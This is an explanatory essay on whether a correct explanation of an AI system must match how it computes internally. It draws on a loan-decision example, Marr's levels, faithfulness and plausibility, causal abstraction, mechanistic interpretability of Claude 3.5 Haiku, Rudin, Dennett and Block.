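# Whether a Correct Explanation of an AI System Must Match How the System Works Inside

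## What it means for an explanation to match the system

Explainable AI, also known as interpretability research, studies how to tell people why an AI system produced the output it did. The field exists because nobody writes the rules of a modern system by hand. Designers set up a neural network, which is a large web of simple numerical units with adjustable connections. A training procedure then adjusts the connections until the outputs are good enough. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how such models learn, but not what they learn. Anyone who wants to explain an output has to work out the reasons afterwards.

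A post-hoc explanation is one made after training, for a model that was not designed to be readable. Many post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to the output. Others are counterfactual explanations, which state what change to the input would have changed the output. A language model can also write out a reason in words. Any of these can satisfy a reader even if it has little to do with how the model computed the output, and people disagree about whether such an explanation can still be correct. The disagreement matters in practice because some laws entitle people to an explanation of automated decisions about them.

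### A refused loan

A system much simpler than a neural network can illustrate the issue. A lender approves an applicant when her income in thousands minus 5 times her number of missed payments is at least 30. An applicant with an income of 40 and 3 missed payments scores 40 − 15 = 25, so the lender refuses her.

Systems that work differently inside could produce this refusal. System A does the arithmetic just described: it multiplies, subtracts and compares the result with 30. System B instead uses a table in which its builder stored precomputed answers for every possible combination of income and missed payments. It finds the row for 40 and 3 and returns "refuse". A and B have the same input-output behaviour because they give the same output for every possible input. System C does A's arithmetic and then runs one more check, which refuses anyone from a certain postcode. Nobody from that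 postcode has applied yet, so C's outputs match A's for every past applicant. Their behaviour still differs, because behaviour includes how a system would respond to inputs it hasn't yet received.

The applicant, who lives elsewhere, asks why the lender refused her. Here are three answers she might get.

| Explanation | System A (formula) | System B (table) | System C (formula and postcode check) |
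|---|---|---|---|
| "One fewer missed payment would have changed the result" | True | True | True for her |
| "Each missed payment was weighed at 5" | True of the behaviour and the computation | True of the behaviour, as a rate of exchange; false of the computation | True of her case; leaves out the postcode check |
| "Your income is below our minimum" | False | False | False |

With 2 missed payments she would have scored exactly 30, and all three systems would have approved her. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, defined explanations of this form. Such an explanation says that the system returned a score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Their example is also a loan, refused at an income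 of £30,000 and available at £45,000. Several counterfactuals can hold at once (our applicant would also have succeeded with an income of 45). Wachter and colleagues stress that counterfactuals describe how the decision depends on external facts and are not meant to convey the algorithm's internal logic. Since A and B respond identically to every change in the inputs, any counterfactual about the inputs that is true of one is also true of the other.

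A and B differ on the statement about weight. A has a step that multiplies missed payments by 5. A feature attribution for the applicant's score in A gives +40 for her income and −15 for her missed payments, which add up to the score. B has no such step and no score, but the answers in its table follow a pattern in which one more missed payment hurts an applicant as much as 5 thousand less income. Even this pattern does not establish that the weight is 5. A system that subtracted 10 times the missed payments from twice the income, and required at least 60, would approve and refuse exactly the same people, yet its weight for each missed payment would be 10. The behaviour therefore determines only the ratio between the weights for income and missed payments, while the weights themselves depend on the computation.

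The remark about income sounds right but is false. None of the systems has a separate income test. The rule does imply a minimum income of 30, because nobody earning less can qualify even with a clean record, but she earns 40. It is true that someone with 3 missed payments needs an income of 45, and the remark's similarity to this fact is probably part of why it would convince her.

An applicant with the same income and record who lives in the postcode that C refuses would also be refused, and C would compute the same 25, but one fewer missed payment would not get her approved. Nobody could learn this from the lender's past decisions. Finding out would require submitting a test application from that postcode or looking inside C.

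### Which "inside" is in question

The phrase "internal architecture" has at least three meanings. Engineers mostly use it for a network's layout, meaning how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. It can also mean the algorithm the network has learned, which training encodes in the strengths of its connections, or the physical hardware. The dispute over explanation is mainly about the learned algorithm. Learning that the lender's network has twelve layers, or who made the chip it runs on, would not help an applicant understand why it refused her. A network with those same twelve layers could have learned either A's rule or C's.

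Networks trained on the same task can also learn different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 8 + 6 = 2 on a dial of 12. Earlier work had found networks that solve the problem by a method named the Clock. Some of the new networks used a qualitatively different method, the Pizza, often in several imperfect copies running side by side. Which method appeared depended on the network's width and on the strength of its attention, the component that combines information from different parts of the input. The switch between methods was sharp. So a network's layout influences its algorithm, but finding out which algorithm it uses still requires examining the network itself.

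In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. The computational level concerns what the device computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it uses to turn inputs into outputs. The implementation level concerns the physical device that carries out those steps.

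Marr's example is a cash register, which computes addition because of what people expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should make no difference, two piles paid for separately should cost as much as one, and returning an item should cancel its price. Those conditions define addition, but they don't determine whether the register works in binary or decimal, or what procedure it uses to add. A child who adds on paper from right to left, carrying digits, may follow the same procedure as the register's transistors.

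On this scheme, A and B compute the same function but differ at the algorithmic level, while C differs from A at the computational level because it computes a different function. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, emphasise the "why" half of the computational level, which requires looking outside the device to the setting where it is used. An applicant who asks why missed payments should count at all is asking such a question. The answer would have to come from facts about who repays loans, because neither A's formula nor B's table contains it.

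Marr concluded that a correct explanation has to address the appropriate level. The afterimage people see after staring at a light bulb can be explained mainly by the physical mechanisms of vision. But few people would accept an explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, if it described neurons and left out the fact that the drawing has two plausible three-dimensional interpretations.

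An explanation of a language model can also be informative without describing any step inside the model. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% when the answer was 29. The likely explanation is that GPT-4 was trained to predict text, and the number 30 appears in text more often than 29.

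The levels are harder to separate in a neural network than in a cash register. Ku and colleagues put artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level, although in Marr's original sense that level would be the physical chip the network runs on. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents a more abstract description that covers the different circuits found in networks that do modular addition, and attributes much of the earlier confusion to comparisons that mixed levels of abstraction. Two people can therefore agree on every number in two networks and still disagree about whether the networks work the same way.

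### Faithfulness and plausibility

Much of the later literature takes its vocabulary from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). The paper uses "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" to mean how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The remark about the applicant's income is plausible but unfaithful for all three systems. For System B, "the row for 40 and 3 contains a refusal" is as faithful as an explanation can be, but the applicant would hardly feel that it explained anything.

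An exact match with the system is not enough to make an explanation good, whether or not some match is necessary. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, point out that a copy of all a model's weights would be perfectly faithful but not at all plausible, whereas one could produce a perfectly plausible explanation by asking people how they would have decided and presenting their answer as the model's. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the first point more formally. For any network and any input, there is a trace of the whole computation, which amounts to a proof that the network gives its output for that input. The trace is usually useless as an explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

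Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it has legal consequences and nothing about it prompts doubt. They add that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging its quality, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. Researchers have nonetheless often evaluated explanations by their plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. Researchers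 usually measure plausibility by computing how much the features in an explanation overlap with those that human annotators marked as important.

Testing faithfulness is harder because nobody can read off a large model's reasoning and compare it with the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how researchers instead rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary with the task and the model. One proxy is to delete the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and see whether the output changes. Another is simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the system's outputs on other inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires at minimum that any such check be able to refute the explanation.

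Several of these tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption without endorsing it, and A and B are a counterexample. Lyu and colleagues reject it on similar grounds, noting that different sorting algorithms all return the same sorted list and that it would be odd to insist that one explanation fits them all. A test built on the assumption would penalize any method that gave A and B different explanations, so anyone who holds that "each missed payment was weighed at 5" is false of B has to reject that test.

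Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the reasoning it describes, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will depart from what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask for ways to determine when a method is faithful enough to be useful. A method might be more faithful for some models, tasks or inputs than for others. For example, System A's formula describes System C perfectly except for applicants from one postcode. A score averaged over all possible applicants might be close to perfect even though the formula fails for applicants from that postcode.

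### Incomplete and false explanations

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, borrow two terms from logic to distinguish leaving something out of an explanation from getting something wrong. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the underlying system, and complete to the extent that it covers all of the system. Describing only some of a system's reasoning reduces completeness, while describing a simpler model than the one the system uses reduces soundness. The lender reduces soundness when it tells the applicant that System B weighed her missed payments at 5. The counterfactual about one fewer missed payment is sound but very incomplete, since it does not mention income.

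Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and completeness separately in explanations of a music recommender that used an ensemble of 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed participants a sample of the actual trees. Less sound ones showed a single tree trained to imitate the ensemble, and the least sound showed a tree with only one feature. Participants who got explanations high in both properties earned three of the top four scores for understanding the system. Completeness seemed to help more than soundness, though people who got the one-feature version found the explanations more demanding and lost trust in them. With 17 participants in four groups, these results are suggestive at most. The study does show that an explainer can independently choose how much to omit and how much to distort.

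The same distinction applies to the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), this text can be a valid derivation of the answer without being the computation that produced it. The text may omit factors that affected the answer. Its words may also function differently for the model than their ordinary meaning suggests to a reader, and adding the missing factors would not correct that.

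Whether an omission makes an explanation false depends on what the speaker claims. Suppose the lender runs System C and tells the applicant, "You scored 25 and needed 30." That is true and explains why she was refused, although it leaves out the postcode check. If the lender adds, "and we judge everyone by that score alone", the explanation is false, even though the check has not yet caused anyone to be refused a loan.

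## The view that a correct explanation must describe the mechanism

An influential school in the philosophy of science holds that explaining what a system does means describing its mechanism, the organised parts and causal steps that produce its behaviour. For AI, this implies that a statement about why a model gave an output is correct only if it is true of the computation inside the model. "Each missed payment was weighed at 5" would then be correct for System A's formula and incorrect for System B's table. Since A and B make the same decisions, defenders of this view have to say why the difference in how they work inside matters.

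### Models that predict without explaining

In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), the philosopher Carl Craver starts with models that predict well but don't explain. Anyone who knows a rooster's daily rhythm can predict the sunrise, but the rooster doesn't make the sun rise. Ptolemy's astronomy predicts the positions of the planets using circles that turn on other circles, yet nobody now believes those circles explain why the planets move.

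Craver's main example is the equation that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that a nerve cell produces. The equation reproduces the pulse's shape, threshold and speed. One of its terms, m³h, governs how easily sodium ions cross the cell's membrane. It can naturally be read as the probability that three particles are all in position and a fourth, which would block the flow, is out of the way. Each of the three is in position with probability m, and the fourth is out of the way with probability h.

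Hodgkin and Huxley nonetheless warned that the equation's success was not evidence for such particles, because equations of a very different form would probably have fitted the data equally well. They had used two variables for sodium instead of one because that made the curves easier to fit. Craver quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk's remark that they could have used lookup tables instead, as System B does. Later researchers found that the ions pass through protein channels that open and close. Craver thinks that until then, people could describe the pulse but not explain it.

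Craver would call the story about the particles a how-possibly model. Such a model describes parts and activities that could produce the behaviour, but its author may not know whether the parts exist. A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that actually produce it. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way.

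Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this distinction into a requirement. They argue that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon, rather than merely redescribing it, only if the model's elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The lender's formula meets this requirement for System A but not for System B, because nothing in B corresponds to the 5. For B, the formula is a how-possibly explanation, even though it predicts every output.

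### What goes wrong when the system changes

Craver admits that historical examples can't settle the matter, since someone could insist that Ptolemy's circles do explain the planets' motion. He replies on practical grounds that people who know the mechanism can answer more questions about what would happen if things were different, including if someone altered the system itself.

Suppose the lender lowers the penalty for a missed payment from 5 to 3. In System A, an engineer changes one number, and the applicant now scores 40 − 9 = 31 and gets her loan. An engineer who believed the same explanation of System B would look for that number, but B doesn't contain it. If an error changed the 5 in A to 50, A would refuse most people with a missed payment, whereas a corrupted row in B would affect only applicants with one combination of income and missed payments. The formula therefore predicts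 B's outputs perfectly only while B is unchanged.

Craver finds indirect support in Daniel Povinelli's experiments with chimpanzees. Povinelli thinks chimpanzees learn regularities between events without forming any idea of hidden causes. His chimpanzees could use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. When he added a small trap to the bottom of the tube, only three of seven learned to insert the stick from the end that kept the peanut out of the trap. Even those three seem to have learned only a rule about which end to use, since they kept following it after Povinelli turned the tube over and the trap no longer had any effect.

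A's formula leaves out System C's postcode check, so it gets C's input-output behaviour wrong. Someone who thinks explanations need only capture behaviour would therefore also reject the formula as an explanation of C, so C is not another argument for the view that explanations must describe the mechanism.

The argument from control is most persuasive for people who can alter a system, such as its engineers. An applicant can change only her own inputs, and counterfactuals about those don't distinguish A from B. Craver's discussion of Snell's law suggests how he might treat such counterfactuals. The law relates the angle at which light enters glass to the angle at which it continues. He accepts that it explains why a laser beam bent by a certain angle, but not why light bends at all when it enters glass. Similarly, an applicant can learn from "one fewer missed payment would have changed the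 result" what her refusal depended on, but not how the system arrived at it.

Philosophers disagree about which explanations the view applies to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, many mechanists hold that all explanations of why or how something happens are in some sense causal. Philosophers who analyse causes in terms of interventions need not accept that claim. Craver himself allows that some explanations may not be mechanistic.

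### A definition for neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for mechanisms inside trained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the neural network, not the software around it. Strictly speaking, a language model only assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Other software chooses one of those pieces, and may also add instructions to the user's question or connect the model to tools. An explanation that refers to this other software is about the whole system.

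An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the model. A companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives the example of someone who says a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation describes a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic, because the aether doesn't exist.

A causal-mechanistic explanation gives the steps from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to something real but gives no steps. Citing a general law isn't enough either. The law that metals expand when heated does not describe how heat lengthens a rod. A mechanistic explanation would describe how heat makes the rod's atoms vibrate harder and move further apart.

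Finally, a falsifiable explanation makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

The companion paper also distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also closely match the model's activations, the lists of numbers a network holds at each point in its computation. As an explanation of System B, A's formula is perfectly behaviourally faithful, but its intermediate values are wrong.

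This definition sets the scope of a field of research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not deny that other kinds of interpretability research are useful, so their definition can't show that every other kind of explanation is incorrect. Restricting explanations to the model can also leave out part of how a decision was made. Suppose a lender's network estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and separate software refuses everyone above a cut-off. A perfect explanation of how the network produced its estimate would omit the cut-off that led to an applicant's refusal.

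### Testing an explanation by swapping internal states

A network's parts aren't labelled, so anyone who requires an explanation to match the mechanism needs a way to test whether it does. Causal abstraction is a theory of what counts as a match. It treats both the explanation and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for how they depend on each other. Researchers pair each variable in the explanation with some part of the network's internal state. They then intervene on the network by changing a state and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The explanation is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the paired parts always have matching effects. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) requires this to hold for every input and every intervention on the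 network.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed explanation is that the network adds the first two numbers, holds their sum in an internal state, and then adds the third. The network outputs 6 when given 1, 2 and 3, but it would do so however it did the addition. To test the explanation, researchers use a procedure called an interchange intervention. They run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record the internal state, which should hold 4 + 5 = 9. They then run the network on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace that state with the recorded one. If the explanation is right, the network will add 3 to 9 and output 12. Other hypotheses about the state lead to different predictions.

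| What the state holds | Normal output for 1, 2, 3 | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 6 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| The first number only | 6 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of all three numbers | 6 | 15 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

A single successful swap is weak evidence, since the network could output 12 for some other reason. Geiger and colleagues let each number range from 0 to 9, which gives 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs to test. If the prediction holds for every pair, and a similar test succeeds for the state that supposedly holds the third number, the explanation is a causal abstraction of the network.

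Finding the sum somewhere in the network would not be enough, because the network might not use it. Researchers often train a small model, called a probe, to read a quantity from a network's activations. Geiger and colleagues constructed a network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. An interchange intervention on that information would not change the output, showing that the network doesn't use it.

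Trained networks may fit such explanations only partly. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. Up to layer 4 it held the numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only the total. In the layers between, the hypothesis that it had added the first two numbers fitted better than hypotheses about other pairs, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and so can use the first number but not the third while it processes the second. Even under the better hypothesis, many swaps did not give the predicted answer.

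Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an explanation that passes 70% of such tests is mostly right or completely misleading. Researchers can always raise the score by claiming less. For example, the hypothesis that the network adds all three numbers at once passed every swap at every layer, but it amounts to saying that the network gets the right answer.

Their solution is to use different explanations for different inputs, and to make no claim about the intermediate steps for inputs that no explanation fits. They tested this on a second task, in which GPT-2 evaluated 64 logical expressions. No single explanation was perfectly accurate for more than about half of the expressions, but one combination was perfectly accurate for 75% and another for 88%.

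### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. When they gave it the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". The obvious explanation is that the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, but it might instead have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in training. The output alone is not enough to tell which happened.

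Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable approximation of Claude out of 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. They traced how the features affected each other and found a route from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. Because the approximation was imperfect, this route was only a hypothesis, so they tested it by intervening on Claude itself.

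When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features that lead the model to name a capital changed little, and Claude named other states' capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated California features identified using a sentence about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento", California's capital. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not explain that answer.

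They also found evidence of the shortcut, which operated alongside the two-step route. It is therefore true that Claude used the fact that Dallas is in Texas, but false that this was the only way it reached "Austin".

The method has other limits. It guarantees some of the internal effects that seem to confirm its results, so Lindsey and colleagues relied mostly on changes in the model's answers. Their tracing gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Someone who required a verified mechanism and had only this method would have had no explanation for most prompts.

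### Rudin's case for readable models

One response to this difficulty is to avoid opaque models when the stakes are high. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". She uses "explanation" as researchers commonly did, to mean a second model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour. If the second model matched the black box perfectly, people could use it instead. So as long as anyone needs the black box, its explanation must be inaccurate for some inputs. Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. If people cannot tell whether a given explanation is wrong, they have no good reason to trust it.

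She adds that even a second model with almost identical outputs may rely on different features from the first. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether people will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only those two. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through those correlations. She would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

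Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use only models that people can read directly, because the explanation of such a model is its computation. She denies that this restriction generally makes predictions worse. For example, a three-rule model that considers only age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

Her claim that explanations must be wrong assumes that an explanation is a substitute for the model. A substitute has to give an output for every input, so it is wrong wherever it differs from the original. A statement can cover only some inputs. For example, "You scored 25 and needed 30" doesn't cover the people System C would refuse for their postcode. Similarly, the combined explanations of Pîslar and colleagues can be exactly right about some inputs without covering how the network handles the rest. A and B also show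 that two models can have matching outputs without being equal.

Rudin's practical advice still holds despite these objections. If a simple formula reproduces every decision System B makes, the lender could use the formula instead and show it to applicants. If the formula reproduces only most of the decisions, someone has to find out which applicants it is true of, and for a black box that can take the kind of work Lindsey and colleagues did.

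Omissions can also leave an explanation with very little content. Rudin discusses saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier used. For one photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps may correctly show which parts of the image the classifier used, but they don't show how it used them.

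Her evidence on accuracy mostly concerns data whose variables already have a clear meaning, such as age or the number of past crimes. Loan applications often contain such data. Her evidence gives much weaker support for replacing a language model that reads free text.

### What an explanation may leave out

Defenders of the view don't require an explanation to match every detail of a network. Craver writes that a complete description of a mechanism would be too unwieldy for prediction and control and would not enlighten anyone. He places explanations on a scale from rough sketches to complete descriptions, and thinks the appropriate amount of detail depends on the question. But he considers it an objective fact whether a particular part is relevant to that question.

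The view also does not require explanations to be about the smallest parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that a neuron's firing can be a single step in one mechanism, and that the opening and closing of ion channels is a further mechanism that explains the firing. Both descriptions are equally mechanistic. Causal abstraction applies the same idea to AI. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes the algorithms researchers look for as "faithful simplifications" of a network's details. A network with millions of connections could have a correct abstraction with only three or four variables.

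The view rules out invented causes. Craver imagines building a model of the nerve pulse out of Swiss cheese. However well the model reproduced the pulse, it would not explain it, because neurons are not made of cheese. He is also wary of words such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which can seem to describe a step when nobody knows what the step is. "The network processes your payment history" could be an example. Some philosophers, however, accept deliberate falsehoods that serve a purpose, and some researchers doubt that a network has a single mechanism to describe.

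By this standard, System B is the hardest of the lender's systems to explain, because it would be true but useless to tell the applicant that her refusal was stored in a table. But a mechanist can also ask where the table came from. If its builder used System A's formula to fill in the rows, the builder gave each missed payment a weight of 5, and that calculation is one of the causes of her refusal. The lender could truthfully tell her this, as long as it did not claim that System B did the weighing.

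## The view that a correct explanation need only capture the pattern of behaviour

A mechanist denies that System A's formula explains System B, even though it predicts every decision B makes. But someone who learned the formula would understand those decisions better than someone who had read the whole table, and on a rival view this is enough to make the formula a correct explanation of B. This view owes most to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was asking a different question: what does it take for a person or a machine to have beliefs?

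### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three stances that a chess player might take towards a computer opponent in order to predict its moves.

From the physical stance, the player would use the laws of physics to trace the electricity through the machine and predict its move. This would work in principle but take far too long. People mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer full of flood water won't work.

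Someone taking the design stance would assume that the computer works as its designers intended and predict its behaviour by following the steps of its program, without knowing anything about its materials. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

From the intentional stance, she would treat the computer as a rational opponent. She would work out the best move given its goal of checkmate, the rules and its information about the board, and expect it to make that move. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program may have weaknesses, but the method narrows the options a great deal. Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that a typical position allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit.

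The intentional stance also yields explanations, such as "the computer left your knight alone because it knew that taking it would cost a rook". In 1971 Dennett claimed only that such talk was useful, and he didn't mind whether people called the computer's information "beliefs" or something else. By 1981 he held that any system really has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in a wide range of cases. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways an interpreter can make sense of as rational.

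Dennett excluded a lectern from the definition, even though attributing beliefs to it can yield a correct prediction. He imagined someone claiming that the lectern in a lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move. He excluded it because everyone knew that already, so the supposed beliefs add no predictive power.

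### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gave an account of when a pattern is really there, in response to the worry that interpretationism can seem to imply that beliefs exist only in the interpreter's mind. His examples were pictures of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, which gives five black bars, and random errors then change some of the dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits (ones and zeros). If there are few errors, "ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions" is a shorter description. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description. A random picture has no shorter description, so it has no pattern.

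By this test, System A's formula describes a real pattern in System B. If B's table covers incomes from 0 to 199 thousand and from 0 to 9 missed payments, it has 2,000 rows, and listing its answers takes 2,000 bits. The formula gives all the answers in one short line.

Dennett also asked whether it matters what produced a pattern. He made a second set of barred pictures by a different process. It scattered dots around five positions, then sharpened the blurred result by repeatedly making small groups of dots match their majority. A close look at the edges of the bars can reveal which process made a picture, but he argued that even someone who knew this could reasonably ignore it and describe the picture as bars. A defender of the pattern view can say the same about A and B.

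System C shows where this tolerance becomes risky. A's formula is a real pattern in C's decisions too, with exceptions for one postcode. According to Dennett, people may list a pattern's exceptions, state only how common they are, or ignore them, depending on their interests. He imagined two people, Jones and Brown, betting on what comes next in some data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts some errors, while Brown finds a further pattern in those errors. Jones can fairly say that his pattern is real because it makes him rich. But that defence only works for someone who cares about the average over many bets, and an applicant from that postcode has only one application. The pattern view therefore has to require that an explanation fit her case, not just most cases.

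Defenders of the view also need an answer to Craver's rooster example, because records of crowing and sunrises contain a pattern that would pass the compression test. Dennett suggested that the patterns he had in mind are causal, because people can test them by changing one thing and watching for a difference in another. In his example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what the sign means to passers-by predicts the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does. Silencing the rooster, by contrast, would not delay the sunrise. So the pattern that matters for explanation is in a system's input-output behaviour, not merely in records of its past behaviour.

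On this view, two conflicting explanations could both be correct. Dennett described two interpreters who attribute different beliefs and desires to the same woman, Ella. Both predict her behaviour well, but they disagree about some important decisions, and each is sometimes right when the other is wrong. Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs. A mechanist would want to look inside Ella to find out. Dennett accepted that more detailed physical evidence could improve the predictions, but he thought that using it meant leaving the intentional stance, not discovering which interpretation had been true.

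### Reasons without neuroscience

The best argument for the pattern view is that people already explain one another successfully without knowing how brains work. Dennett imagined a contest between a person and a Martian who can predict everything from physics alone. Both hear Mrs Gardner tell a caller that it's fine to bring the boss to dinner and ask the caller to pick up some wine. The person predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away.

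Dennett argued that the Martian would still be missing something. Suppose a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martian could predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by the broker or anyone else, would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way. If the Martian didn't see this, it wouldn't understand why the market responded.

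Two loan officers could refuse an applicant for the same reason, her missed payments, even though no two brains are alike. An account of one officer's neurons that left out this shared reason would omit the most useful thing to tell the applicant. This is a good reason to doubt that more mechanical detail always makes an explanation better. People accept a loan officer's reasons without asking for a brain scan, though whether it would be fair to demand more of a machine is a separate question.

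Some philosophers apply interpretationism to AI. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, programs that plan with a language model and store their observations, plans and goals as text. In one experiment, researchers placed several agents in a simulated town called Smallville and gave one of them the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That agent invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that little would unify these conversations if the agent did not have the goal of holding a party. They conclude that, according to interpretationism, such agents have beliefs and desires.

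List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, similarly proposes asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to view an AI system as an agent with goals. But he expects many people to find Dennett's version "too interpretivist", because it can seem to make agency depend on how others see the system.

### Block's conversation machine

The most famous objection to the pattern view uses a much larger version of System B. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He imagined a machine that can hold any typed conversation lasting up to an hour. Only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour, so a large team of programmers writes out every one in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

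When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth. This continues until the hour is up. The machine can reply sensibly to anything the person types, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He credits any clever pun it makes to the programmer who thought of it.

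Block compares the machine to someone who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. People who discovered the trick would stop admiring this player's chess, even though the moves would be the same. If Block is right, an explanation that cites reasons can also fit the behaviour and still be false. For example, "It made that joke to cheer you up" may fit the machine's conversation perfectly, even though the machine had no such purpose.

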